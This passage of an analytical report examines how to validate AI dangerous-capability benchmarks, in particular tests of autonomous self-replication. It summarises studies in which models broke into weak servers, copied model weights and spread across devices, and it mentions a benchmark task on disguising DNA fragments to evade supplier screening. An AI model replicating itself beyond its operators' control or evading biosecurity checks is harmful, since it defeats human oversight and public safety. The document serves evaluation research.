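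In psychology and health research, the corresponding method is to compare *known groups*. Researchers test groups that they have independent reason to think differ in some attribute, and check whether the scores differ as expected. *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, which concerns a Swedish scale of how much care hospital patients need, makes such predictions for different wards. Patients on a combined medicine and stroke unit should need more basic care than cardiac patients, who tend to be younger and more mobile, while patients in two similar stroke units should score the same. The prediction of no difference is useful because a scale that gave every unit a different score would fail it. An AI evaluator could similarly check that two versions of a model that differ only in tone get the same replication score.

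However, a difference between groups is only modest evidence that a test is valid. *Translation, validation, and comparison of genetic knowledge scales in Greek and German* reports on a questionnaire completed by 36 Germans with low knowledge of genetic technologies and 141 with high knowledge. The high-knowledge group scored significantly better, but the reported statistics imply that a randomly chosen member would outscore a randomly chosen member of the low-knowledge group only about 77 percent of the time, counting ties as half. In the Greek sample of 66 and 77 people, the figure was 84 percent. A developer has to decide about one particular model, and a benchmark could pass this kind of check and still get that model wrong. The participants had also rated their own knowledge, so the check is only as reliable as those ratings.

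### Human experts and novices

People are convenient known cases for many dangerous capabilities, since their training and work record show roughly what they can do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answer written and multiple-choice biology questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. The questions came from existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which also had scores from experts working without AI. Another 47 novices with scientific or technical training worked on coding tasks and other long problems, usually one each.

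One of those coding tasks came from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which tested experts on its three tasks: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory can join together, disguising fragments so that DNA suppliers' screening does not recognise them, and programming a laboratory robot. The experts had doctorates in biology or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished.

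| Test | Novices without AI | Experts without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 31.0% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 16.7% | 33% (12 people) |
| ABC-Bench, screening evasion | – | 22% (13 people) |
| ABC-Bench, laboratory robot | – | 20% (9 people) |

Where both groups were scored, the experts scored about two to four times as high as the novices. This is some evidence that the tests measure biological skill. The fragment-design comparison is the weakest of the three because its two scores come from separate studies with different conditions.

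However, the experts' own scores are low. With a pass mark of 50 percent, the average expert would fail all five tests, so a failing score would be weak evidence that a model lacks the skills of a trained biologist. Few biologists may be able to program well enough, since Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues found both biological and programming errors in the submissions. The experts may also have needed more than $200 and five hours to do their best work, just as a model's score depends on how well its abilities are elicited.

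All the tested models beat the median expert on all three tasks. This shows that the models have the experts' capability only if the tasks measure the same thing in models and in humans, which Burden called validity across subjects. Comparing two groups of humans can't establish that. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who had help from language models scored 27.7 percent on the virology test, more than the experts, but they had not become virologists. Their score measures what a novice and a model can do together, which may well be what an evaluator worried about misuse wants to know.

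Some human baselines include only skilled people. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), ten professionals and several AI agents looked for security flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent found nine valid flaws and beat nine of the ten professionals. The comparison is demanding and the setting is realistic, but without a group of beginners, the study can't show how much of the exercise an unskilled person could have done with a standard scanning program.

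Human baselines are also scarce for long tasks. METR times skilled people on its software tasks to estimate each task's difficulty. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), these people average about five years of relevant experience and must first pass a qualifying task. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite with an estimated length of eight hours or more, only five have a measured human time. Keeping a network of copies running for weeks would take longer than any of these tasks.

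Readers can judge a human baseline only if the developer describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers would state who the human participants were, how they recruited and motivated them, and how the human test differed from the model's. Developers with no human baseline would explain why and offer another comparison. Without such details, readers can't tell whether a model that scores "above human average" was compared with virologists or with laypeople.

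### Older and weakened models

Models can also serve as known cases. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked models to break into a vulnerable server on an isolated network, copy a language model and its software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Excluding refusals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, Opus 4.5 in 6 of 37 and Opus 4.6 in 29 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none of 47 runs, GPT-5.1 in none of 85 and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36.

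A replication benchmark that ranked the oldest models highest would be suspect. But a ranking that favors newer models is weak evidence that the benchmark measures replication, because newer models are better at nearly everything and a test of tax law might produce the same order. Comparing models that differ only in the capability under test is more informative.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of the same size from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to dangerous biology removed. The filtered models kept their general abilities but did worse on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. They also largely resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, whereas several hundred steps are usually enough to undo other safeguards. This suggests that the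 filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than withholding it, which makes them unusually good negative cases.

The filtered models are negative cases only for what a model knows by itself, because they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. The check is also partly circular. The filter's keywords came from a collection of documents that accompanies WMDP, so the filtered models would be expected to do worse on it. A biology test with no connection to the filter would be a better check.

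Developers sometimes use existing models as a reference without establishing what those models can do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new coding model with three others on WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions. The new model answered 78.1 percent correctly, and the others between 83.2 and 86.4 percent. This result supports the claim that releasing the new model adds little to what people can already get, but it doesn't show that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, since the other three may have it.

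### Programs that pass without the ability

The simplest negative case is a program that does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It passed 38 percent of them, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some simulated customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts an unchanged booking as a success. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks. A replication benchmark would have the same fault if it gave full points for avoiding detection to a model that never started a copy.

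*The Double Measurement Confound* also describes a check on the scoring rule that requires no model. The scoring program correctly gave full marks to the record of a successful run and zero to the same record with one database entry corrupted. An evaluator could test a replication benchmark the same way, using logs from a working copy and from one that starts but cannot answer.

Multiple-choice tests allow a different shortcut. O'Brien and colleagues report that 405 of the WMDP-Bio questions (31.81 percent) could be answered correctly without seeing the question. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, since each question has four options, but others probably come from clues in the wording of the options, which let a model score points for biology it doesn't know.

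Dangerous-capability benchmarks for agents have similar problems. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. An empty program is easy to run, so every benchmark should be tested with one. It is far harder to ensure that no system can pass without the mechanism behind the capability, because some systems that lack the mechanism imitate the capability well.

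### The computer worm

A computer worm is a program that spreads copies of itself from machine to machine without human help. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared Air and colleagues' experiment to such malware, telling the Guardian that "Malware has been moving copies of itself around for decades," as Futurism reports. Whether worms replicate autonomously depends on the definition, even though nobody disputes what they do.

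- **Copying only.** If autonomous replication means making working copies of oneself without human help, an ordinary worm counts.
- **Copying and adapting.** If the system must also cope with conditions that its makers did not prepare it for, an ordinary worm does not count. It follows a fixed routine and stops when it meets only machines without the flaw it exploits.
- **Copying, adapting and paying its way.** Wijk's definition also requires the system to earn money and obtain computing power with it, which rules out the worm for a second reason.

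An evaluator who thinks a worm should not count could restrict the definition to AI systems, but this wouldn't fix the benchmark. A weak language model that merely starts a ready-made worm would still pass.

Changing the environment is a better way to distinguish a model's ability to replicate itself from that of an ordinary worm. In one of Air and colleagues' demonstrations, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt that contained no attack code and copied itself across three further machines in succession, each with a different security flaw. A worm written only for the first flaw would have stopped at the second machine, but one with attacks for all three flaws would have reached every machine. Evaluators therefore have to use flaws that a worm's programmer could not have foreseen, and replace them once they become public.

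In the same experiment, the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of a Qwen model. If replication means copying oneself, Opus 4.6's 29 successes were not replication, though they are good evidence that a model of similar skill could replicate if it had access to its own weights. In some runs, the agent produced a working copy by downloading the Qwen weights from a public website instead of transferring the ones on its own machine.

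Whether a worm should count depends on what people are afraid of. If they fear software that is hard to remove because it is on too many machines, a worm is a positive case, and perhaps a better one than a language model. O'Reilly points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy of a model would be very conspicuous. If they fear a system that finds new ways around its opponents, an ordinary worm is a negative case. An evaluator who has not decided between these fears can't use the worm to validate a benchmark, but trying to classify it is a quick way to find out that the decision is still open.

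### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a benchmark classifies ten known cases correctly. If its true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for e gives the highest error rate that the record does not rule out at 95 percent confidence:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a benchmark classifies ten known cases without an error, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 26 percent. A benchmark with that error rate would get all ten right about one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to 5 percent takes 59 cases without an error, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299.

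The evidence is weaker still when the two kinds of error have different consequences, as they do for dangerous capabilities. If five of the ten cases are positive and five negative, the results are consistent with up to 45 percent of capable systems failing the benchmark and, separately, up to 45 percent of incapable ones passing it.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator drew the known cases at random from the cases the benchmark will be used to classify. This is almost never true, because people agree on a case's status mainly when the case is easy. Suppose a benchmark misclassifies 2 percent of easy cases and 40 percent of hard ones. It has an 82 percent chance of a perfect record on ten easy cases (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). If half the models it later classifies are hard cases, it will misclassify about 21 percent of them all. Testing hundreds more easy cases would not reveal the error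 rate on hard ones.

GPT-5 failed to copy a model in all 47 of its runs, and GPT-5.1 failed in all 85. By the same formula, their success rates could still be as high as 6.2 percent and 3.5 percent, respectively. These limits apply only to those models with those prompts and tools. GPT-5.4 came out four months after GPT-5.1 and succeeded in a third of its runs. Known cases are also less informative when they resemble each other, since ten models from one developer may share the same quirks and provide little more evidence than one or two independent cases.

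### Missing positive cases

Evaluators have hardly any agreed examples of models with the capabilities that people fear most. For instance, they have no agreed example of a model that has kept itself running for months while people tried to shut it down.

Positive cases, meaning systems known to have the dangerous capability, matter most when a developer releases a model because it failed a benchmark. Only these cases can be used to check whether every capable system would pass. The blog Planned Obsolescence complains that tests for biological weapons work in one direction only, because an AI that fails is probably safe but one that passes may still not be dangerous. The complaint about passing scores is fair, but without positive cases, the conclusion that a failing AI is probably safe depends on how easy the task writers think the tasks are.

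One reply is to use positive cases for parts of the capability, meaning people or systems known to have those parts. A system administrator can't copy herself onto a server, but she can rent one and install a language model on it. If competent administrators often fail a task that every capable system supposedly passes, the task is probably harder than it looks. Systems that succeeded in Air and colleagues' experiment are also positive cases. Opus 4.6 broke into a weakly defended server and set up a model there, so a benchmark that found it incapable of this would be wrong. However, the targets had a single easy flaw and no defences, so the experiment doesn't show that any system can replicate against opposition.

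Evaluators can also try to create a positive case safely. Planned Obsolescence proposes a trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI help and half with only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000 and perhaps three months in a secure laboratory. If the group with AI help did much better, their model would be a positive case for something very close to the feared capability. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that people might still disagree about whether a success rate of 5 percent would be enough or whether it should be 50 percent. Real incidents also provide positive cases, but only after the harm that the benchmark was meant to help prevent has occurred.

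These replies are good enough for components such as installing a model or finding a software flaw, but they provide almost no test of the assumption that every system capable of long-term survival against determined opponents would pass.

### Clear cases and borderline ones

The other main objection is that a benchmark can classify every clear case correctly and still be no help with borderline ones, such as Smith's man of five foot ten. *Psychometric evaluation of the Korean version of the Diabetes Symptom Checklist-Revised (DSC-R)* reports results that fit this pattern. Patients with severe depression averaged 8.31 on the checklist and those with moderate depression 4.00, and the checklist distinguished these groups from each other and from the rest. Patients with mild depression averaged 2.29 and those with none 1.50, a difference too small to distinguish them reliably, even though these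 were the two largest groups in the study.

A defender of known cases can answer that clear cases still eliminate bad benchmarks. This matters because the airline tasks of τ-bench got the clearest possible case wrong more than a third of the time. Evaluators can also look for intermediate cases, such as graduate students who know more than novices and less than experts, or a model like Opus 4.5 that copies itself or another model only occasionally. People may disagree about whether such a case has the capability, but they can often agree that it is more capable than one system and less capable than another, and a good benchmark should reproduce that order.

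Evaluators can also leave the borderline undecided. If every known incapable system scores below 10 and every known capable one scores above 60, they can treat a score of 35 as a reason for closer study and not as a verdict. This is sensible as long as few models score in between. The Claude models in Air and colleagues' experiment scored 6, 16 and then 81 percent over nine months, so a developer relying on such a gap would have had one release within it to study before the next scored above it.

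## Evidence from comparing independent formalisations

If several people independently formalise a vague concept and their definitions classify every case the same way, that is some evidence that they have captured the concept, because they would be unlikely to all make the same mistake. This is one of the main arguments for the Church-Turing thesis. Evaluators might hope for similar support if teams that wrote their own tests of autonomous replication found the same models capable.

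### How logicians proved that three definitions agree

The three definitions of effective calculability from the 1930s look very different. In Church's λ-calculus, everything is a function, including the numbers. The number 3 is the operation of applying a function three times, and people calculate by substituting expressions into one another. To define the recursive functions, one starts with a few simple functions of whole numbers, such as adding 1, and builds others by feeding the output of one function into another, defining each value from the one before it, and searching for the smallest number that meets some condition. A Turing machine only reads and writes symbols, with no built-in arithmetic.

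Kleene proved in 1936 that every recursive function is λ-definable. Turing proved in 1937 that every λ-definable function is Turing-computable and that every Turing-computable function is recursive. The three sets of functions are therefore the same.

Each proof gives a procedure for translating one kind of definition into another, such as a Turing machine into a recursive function.

1. Code each moment of the calculation as a single number. If the machine is in state 2, its head is on square 3 and its tape reads 1011 (which is 11 in binary), the number could be 2² × 3³ × 5¹¹. Anyone who factorises it gets the state, the position and the tape back.
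2. Write a function that turns the number for one moment into the number for the next. Simple arithmetic is enough, because the machine's next move depends only on its state and the symbol under its head.
3. Search for the smallest number of steps after which the machine has stopped, and read the answer off the tape.

The other translations work similarly. Substitution in the λ-calculus follows fixed rules for rewriting symbols, so a Turing machine can do it. Kleene found λ-expressions for the basic recursive functions and for each way of building new functions from them. These translations work for every machine and every expression, so a few pages of proof can cover infinitely many functions.

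### What the agreement is worth

The proofs relate exact definitions to each other. Connecting those definitions to the informal notion takes a further argument that their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that three logicians work independently, and that each has an even chance of finding the right set of functions and otherwise picks one of twenty equally likely wrong sets. The probability that all three are right is 1/8, and the probability that all three pick the same wrong set is 1/8 × 1/400. If they agree, the odds are therefore 400 to 1 that they are right.

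This assumes that their errors are independent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the logicians share an assumption that leads them all to the same wrong set, the probability that three who agree are right falls from over 99 percent to about 53 percent. If a fourth agrees, it falls to 36 percent, because four logicians who share the assumption are certain to agree, while four working independently will seldom all be right. With numbers like these, very close agreement is evidence that the logicians share an assumption.

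Church and Kleene worked together at Princeton, where the logician Kurt Gödel had presented his definition of recursiveness in lectures in 1934. Turing developed his definition in Cambridge before he learned of Church's, so its agreement with the Princeton definitions is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other. Gödel had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory, and Turing's analysis of a person calculating by rote persuaded him after the equivalence of λ-definability and recursiveness had not.

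Kreisel later asked what rules out a systematic error. Logic has an example of definitions that agree exactly and are all too narrow. In 1967 Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied a small programming language in which a program must fix the number of times each loop repeats before the loop begins. They proved that its programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which are the recursive functions that can be built without unlimited search. This agreement doesn't show that primitive recursion captures effective calculability, because both definitions leave out Ackermann's function, which is calculable. They leave it out because both fix the length of every repetition in advance.

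This objection does not defeat the Church-Turing thesis because known cases and Turing's analysis also support it. The agreement among independent formalisations mainly shows that the definition does not depend on a choice of notation or machinery.

### Feasible computation has no agreed definition

Computer scientists have a similar result for polynomial time, their usual stand-in for feasible computation. A machine with one tape can imitate T steps of a machine with several tapes in roughly T² steps at most. The square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so both machines solve the same problems in polynomial time. Linear time depends more on the choice of machine. A machine with two tapes can check whether a string reads the same backwards in time proportional to its length, while a machine with one tape needs time proportional to the square of the length.

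But this agreement is about machines, while the disputes about feasibility are about what is practical. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length 10, while one that takes 1.001ⁿ steps is exponential but needs only about 22,000 steps for an input of length 10,000.

Computer scientists also define efficient computation in other ways. Some allow the machine to make random choices as long as it seldom errs, though nobody has proved whether this lets it solve more problems in polynomial time. Others allow a quantum computer, which can factorise large numbers in polynomial time, while no known method can do so on an ordinary machine. The right definition depends on the equipment one expects to have and the errors one will accept, so none has replaced the others.

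### Tests of AI replication

People who define AI replication face similar choices. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues count it as self-replication when a system autonomously creates a separate, running copy of itself, with the same functionality, on a device it can access. The copy must accept new instructions and must not depend on the original to survive. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), the same group also required the copy to remain alive afterwards.

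*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Fudan University group's definition and adds that the replication must persist and work in different computing environments. It rates replication on a six-level scale, from copying a file within one folder to managing copies across many systems, and rates persistence on a matching scale.

Anthropic published its own study, "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter", on October 12, 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the experiments in detail. The table compares these studies with the hacking and copying experiment by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research.

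| Test | What must be copied | What the system is given | What counts as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues | Its own weights and agent software | A command line, and a passkey to a service that allocates a target machine | The copy runs on the target and answers a greeting | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials; the best rate was 70% |
| Raizada and colleagues | Its own code or program file, in two of five tasks | A command line in a small container, and a second container for one task | Varies by task, such as a duplicate file or a process that keeps running | 26 of 40 model-task pairs (65%); three of eight models passed all five tasks |
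| Air and colleagues, open models | Its own weights and agent software | Standard tools and a deliberately weak server | The copy answers requests | 0 to 33% of runs, excluding refusals |
| Air and colleagues, closed models | Another model's weights and agent software | The same, plus the other model's files | The installed model answers requests | 0 to 81% of runs, excluding refusals |
| Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware | A small model, Llama 3.1 8B | Eight simulated devices with access left open | The small model runs on each device | GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials, and seven in the other |

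Pan and colleagues also refer in places to nine successful systems, but their main count is 11.

### What has to be copied

The studies differ most in what "itself" refers to. A language-model agent consists of the model's weights, which often take up many gigabytes, and the agent software, which is usually small. Pan and colleagues require the system to copy both. In SOCK, the system copies only its "code or binary", and the containers have 1,024 megabytes of disk space, too little for weights of that size.

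Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 30 percent of its trials for Pan and colleagues. It has 14.8 billion parameters and takes up about 30 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it could not have copied its weights within SOCK's limits. GLM-4.5 passed all five SOCK tasks, but the two models did different things, so these results don't show that GLM-4.5 is better at replicating.

None of the five SOCK tasks requires a running copy on another machine, although Raizada and colleagues include "functioning and running" in their definition of self-replication. Three of the tasks require no copy. For example, a model can pass one of them by scheduling a harmless script to restart at intervals. In the task that involves a second container, the model has to put its code there and report where it is, but does not have to run it.

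Closed models pose a different problem because their weights stay on the developer's servers. If such a model copied its agent software to a new machine, the copy would still send its queries to the developer, who could stop both by switching off one server. Pan and colleagues mainly chose open models for this reason. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) define self-replication as deploying "a complete, functional replica" on other machines without human supervision. They add a scenario in which the model is under persistent threat of termination. Six of their 13 models are proprietary, and whether a proprietary model could meet the definition depends on whether "complete" includes the weights.

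Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in Air and colleagues' experiment, but it installed Qwen3.5-122B's weights rather than its own. The best system by Pan and colleagues' definition would therefore be Qwen3.6-27B, which copied its own weights in 16 of 48 runs.

However, Opus 4.6 did install a model that can replicate. Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy of itself in 9 of its own 47 runs, so it could sometimes have continued replicating without Opus 4.6. People who fear uncontrolled spreading may not care much that the copies weren't copies of Claude. Air and colleagues use the closed models to estimate how well open models might do as they improve, and that use doesn't depend on calling the result self-replication.

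Pan and colleagues report that METR, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also tested whether systems could install a different, publicly available model. Pan and colleagues consider this less serious than a system copying itself, because the copy could go on to replicate and a small public model could not. The Qwen result shows that whether a public model can replicate depends on which model is chosen.

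### What the system has to obtain for itself

Pan and colleagues gave each system the passkey for obtaining a new container and one instruction, to replicate itself there. The system had to work out the procedure alone. The researchers had also left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the system had to notice what was missing and install it.

Pan and colleagues contrast their results with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported that their models could complete only a few of the sub-tasks needed for replication. The contrast is surprising because the models that succeeded in Pan and colleagues' test ranked well below OpenAI's o1 on public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies did not elicit their models' full ability. In Pan and colleagues' test, the agent software made the model state what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead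 before each action.

That may be right, but the tasks differed too. OpenAI's tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, whereas Pan and colleagues' systems already held a valid passkey. Because the models, agent software and tasks all changed at once, the results don't show which change caused the difference.

Air and colleagues required the system to break into the target to gain access. Their results suggest that breaking in and copying are separate skills. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of its runs but produced a working copy in only 19 percent. Qwen3.5-35B gained control in 36 percent of runs and never produced a working copy. A model could therefore do well on Pan and colleagues' test and badly on this one, or vice versa.

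### What counts as success

Pan and colleagues count a system as capable if it succeeds at least once in ten trials. A system with a true success rate of only 5 percent would pass that test about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If they had required success in at least half of the trials, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-32B would still have qualified, at 70 percent each, but Qwen2.5-14B would not. Neither rule is wrong in itself, but the count of 11 capable systems out of 32 depends on which one is used.

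SOCK's two measures rank the same models in very different orders. One is the number of tasks passed. The other is an "R-score" out of 100, which rewards success, speed, avoiding detection and staying within computing resource limits. A model that fails a task can still get partial credit for progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but had the lowest R-score of the eight models, 7.58. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two but tied for the highest, 52.76.

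Raizada and colleagues explain that Gemini 2.5 Pro was slow and over budget on two tasks, and that near-zero scores sharply lower the geometric mean they use. The R-score may be a useful measure of efficiency, but it is a poor measure of whether a model can replicate, because it is lower for models that succeed slowly.

In Air and colleagues' study, the comparison between models depends on whether refusals count as failures. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeed in 33 percent of runs. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.6-27B succeeds in 27 percent (16 of 59) and GPT-5.4 in 15 percent (12 of 82).

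A definition might also require that the copy can make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this by starting new runs from machines on which an earlier run had succeeded. Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 19 percent of runs against the first target, 9 percent against the second and 6 percent against the third. If the stages are independent and no stage gets a second attempt, the chance of a chain of three copies is about one in a thousand (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001). Qwen3.6-27B spread across three machines in a demonstration, so such chains can happen, but one demonstration isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

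### Anthropic's study and its critics

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* paraphrases Anthropic's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control. Anthropic was particularly interested in models small enough to run on cheap household devices, because no one could shut off software on such devices from a central point.

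The company tested parts of this scenario separately. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another experiment, the researchers ran Gemma4-26B, a Google model, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes. None of the success criteria in the table sets a minimum speed, and a model this slow could still answer a greeting in under a minute.

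Small models also improved when they were given notes from earlier ones. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 45 to 84 percent by the fifth generation. A descendant that works better than its ancestor does not quite have "the same functionality", so it is harder to call it a copy, though it is presumably more worrying.

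Only the experiment with eight simulated devices tested the whole sequence of spreading from one machine to the next. GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. No other open model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction.

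Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, objected to the way Anthropic presented these results. In a post included in Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), he noted that the ports were "deliberately unauthenticated" and that the capable model ran on separate servers. He called the work interesting engineering, but not yet evidence of AI worms spreading in the real world. The opinion piece adds that Anthropic reached its warning by combining experiments that had no real connection. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "a more than hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026).

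Anthropic seems to accept most of the facts behind these objections. *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a critical piece on the political website Freedom Bunker, quotes the company as calling its result an "upper bound on real-world success" because the break-in step was so easy. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that, by Anthropic's account, models with under 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The warning about household devices depends on a forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

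The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the result counts as replication. GLM-5.2 did replicate if the term means spreading working models from machine to machine without human help, but not by Pan and colleagues' definition, because it copied neither its own weights nor anything with its own functionality. The critics have the better case on the point that matters most for Anthropic's scenario, which is whether such a program can be shut down from a single place. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told reporters he worried that there might be no such place, but in the experiment there was one, the server that ran GLM-5.2.

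Still, the objection does not count against the forecast itself. Testing with a large remote model is a reasonable way to find out how much skill the sequence requires, and it gives a target to measure small models against. The evidence would be stronger if a small model had completed the sequence on hardware like the TV boxes.

### What the tests have in common

Pan and colleagues, Air and colleagues and Anthropic each found at least one system that could get a language model running on another machine with no human help along the way. They used different models, agent software and targets, so this narrow claim doesn't depend on one experiment's particular setup.

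The tests share several omissions, however, much as primitive recursion and Meyer and Ritchie's programming language share a restriction on loops. In all three experiments, the researchers told the system to replicate or spread, put suitable machines within its reach, and did not have anyone try to stop it. None of the systems had to pay for computing power. Raizada and colleagues say they left this out because it was too complex to simulate, although they consider it central to the higher levels of persistence. Wijk's threshold includes earning money, so none of the tests would show that a system meets it. More tests with the same omissions could agree without providing any further evidence that a model could survive by itself.

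The definitions are also less independent than Turing's was. Raizada and colleagues extend the definition by Pan and colleagues, who follow the evaluation methods of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Borrowing makes results easier to compare, but a mistake in an early definition can carry over into later ones.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies it reviewed had conflicting results.

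### Why tests can agree only on the systems tested

To check whether two benchmarks agree, evaluators have to run both on the same systems, and few have done this for replication. GPT-5 is the only model with results in more than one of the studies by Pan and colleagues, Raizada and colleagues, and Air and colleagues. It passed two of the five SOCK tasks and never produced a working copy in Air and colleagues' experiment. Whether those results agree depends on which two tasks it passed and where one sets the pass mark for SOCK.

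Testing more models on both benchmarks would help, but it could not prove that the benchmarks always agree, whereas the equivalence proofs did prove this for definitions of computability. If two benchmarks classified 20 randomly drawn models the same way, their results might still differ on up to 14 percent of similar models, at 95 percent confidence. They might differ far more often on next year's models, which the sample could not include. Kleene and Turing did not have to sample functions, because they had a method for turning any definition of one kind into a definition of the other.

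Nobody has a method for showing that any system able to pass one benchmark must be able to pass another, whatever the system is like inside. People can follow a Turing machine's program step by step, but they cannot work out from a language model's weights whether it will repair a failed installation. The model may pass one test and fail another because it uses a particular tool badly.

In a few cases, passing one test guarantees passing another. In one variant of Air and colleagues' experiment, the system had to make a working copy and then start it on the next target. Any run that meets this condition, including runs by future models, also meets the condition of making a working copy. This is guaranteed only because one success rule includthe other in the same set-up. The guarantee would not hold if the stricter test used a different network and different tools.

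Evaluators could learn more by changing one condition at a time and testing the same models under every version. They might vary whether the system copies its own weights or another model's, whether it is given access to the target or has to obtain it, and whether the copy has to make a further copy. Testing ten models ten times on each of the eight resulting versions would take 800 runs, fewer than the roughly 1,000 that Air and colleagues carried out. If a model passed all eight versions, its verdict would not depend on these choices. If it passed only some, the evaluator would know which part of the definition to debate.

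## Evidence from correlations between benchmarks

Evaluators can also compare how different benchmarks rank a large set of models. If two teams independently write replication benchmarks that rank 50 models in nearly the same order, the benchmarks may be measuring the same thing. The scores can agree even when the teams define replication differently.

When psychologists compare tests, they look for *convergent* evidence, which is a strong correlation between tests of the same attribute, and *discriminant* evidence, which is a weaker correlation between tests of different attributes. An evaluator needs both. If a replication benchmark correlates at 0.8 with both another replication benchmark and a history quiz, the agreement gives no reason to think that either replication benchmark measures replication in particular.

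### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Scores on two tests may also correlate because the tests have the same format. A model that is good at eliminating wrong options will do well on multiple-choice tests of any subject. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate the effect of the trait being measured from that of the method. The investigator measures several traits, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

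Suppose an evaluator tests many models on replication and on biology, using both a quiz and practical tasks for each. The invented results might look like this:

| | Replication quiz | Biology quiz | Replication tasks | Biology tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replication quiz | 1 | | | |
| Biology quiz | 0.45 | 1 | | |
| Replication tasks | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1 | |
| Biology tasks | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1 |

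- **Same skill, different methods (0.70 and 0.65).** These are the convergent correlations, and they should be high.
- **Different skills, different methods (0.25 and 0.20).** These should be much lower.
- **Different skills, same method (0.45 and 0.40).** These are higher than 0.25 and 0.20 because the tests share a format. They should still be lower than the convergent correlations, as they are here.

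If tests of the same skill by different methods had correlated at about 0.4, and tests of different skills by the same method at about 0.7, the quiz scores would mostly have reflected skill at taking quizzes.

### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

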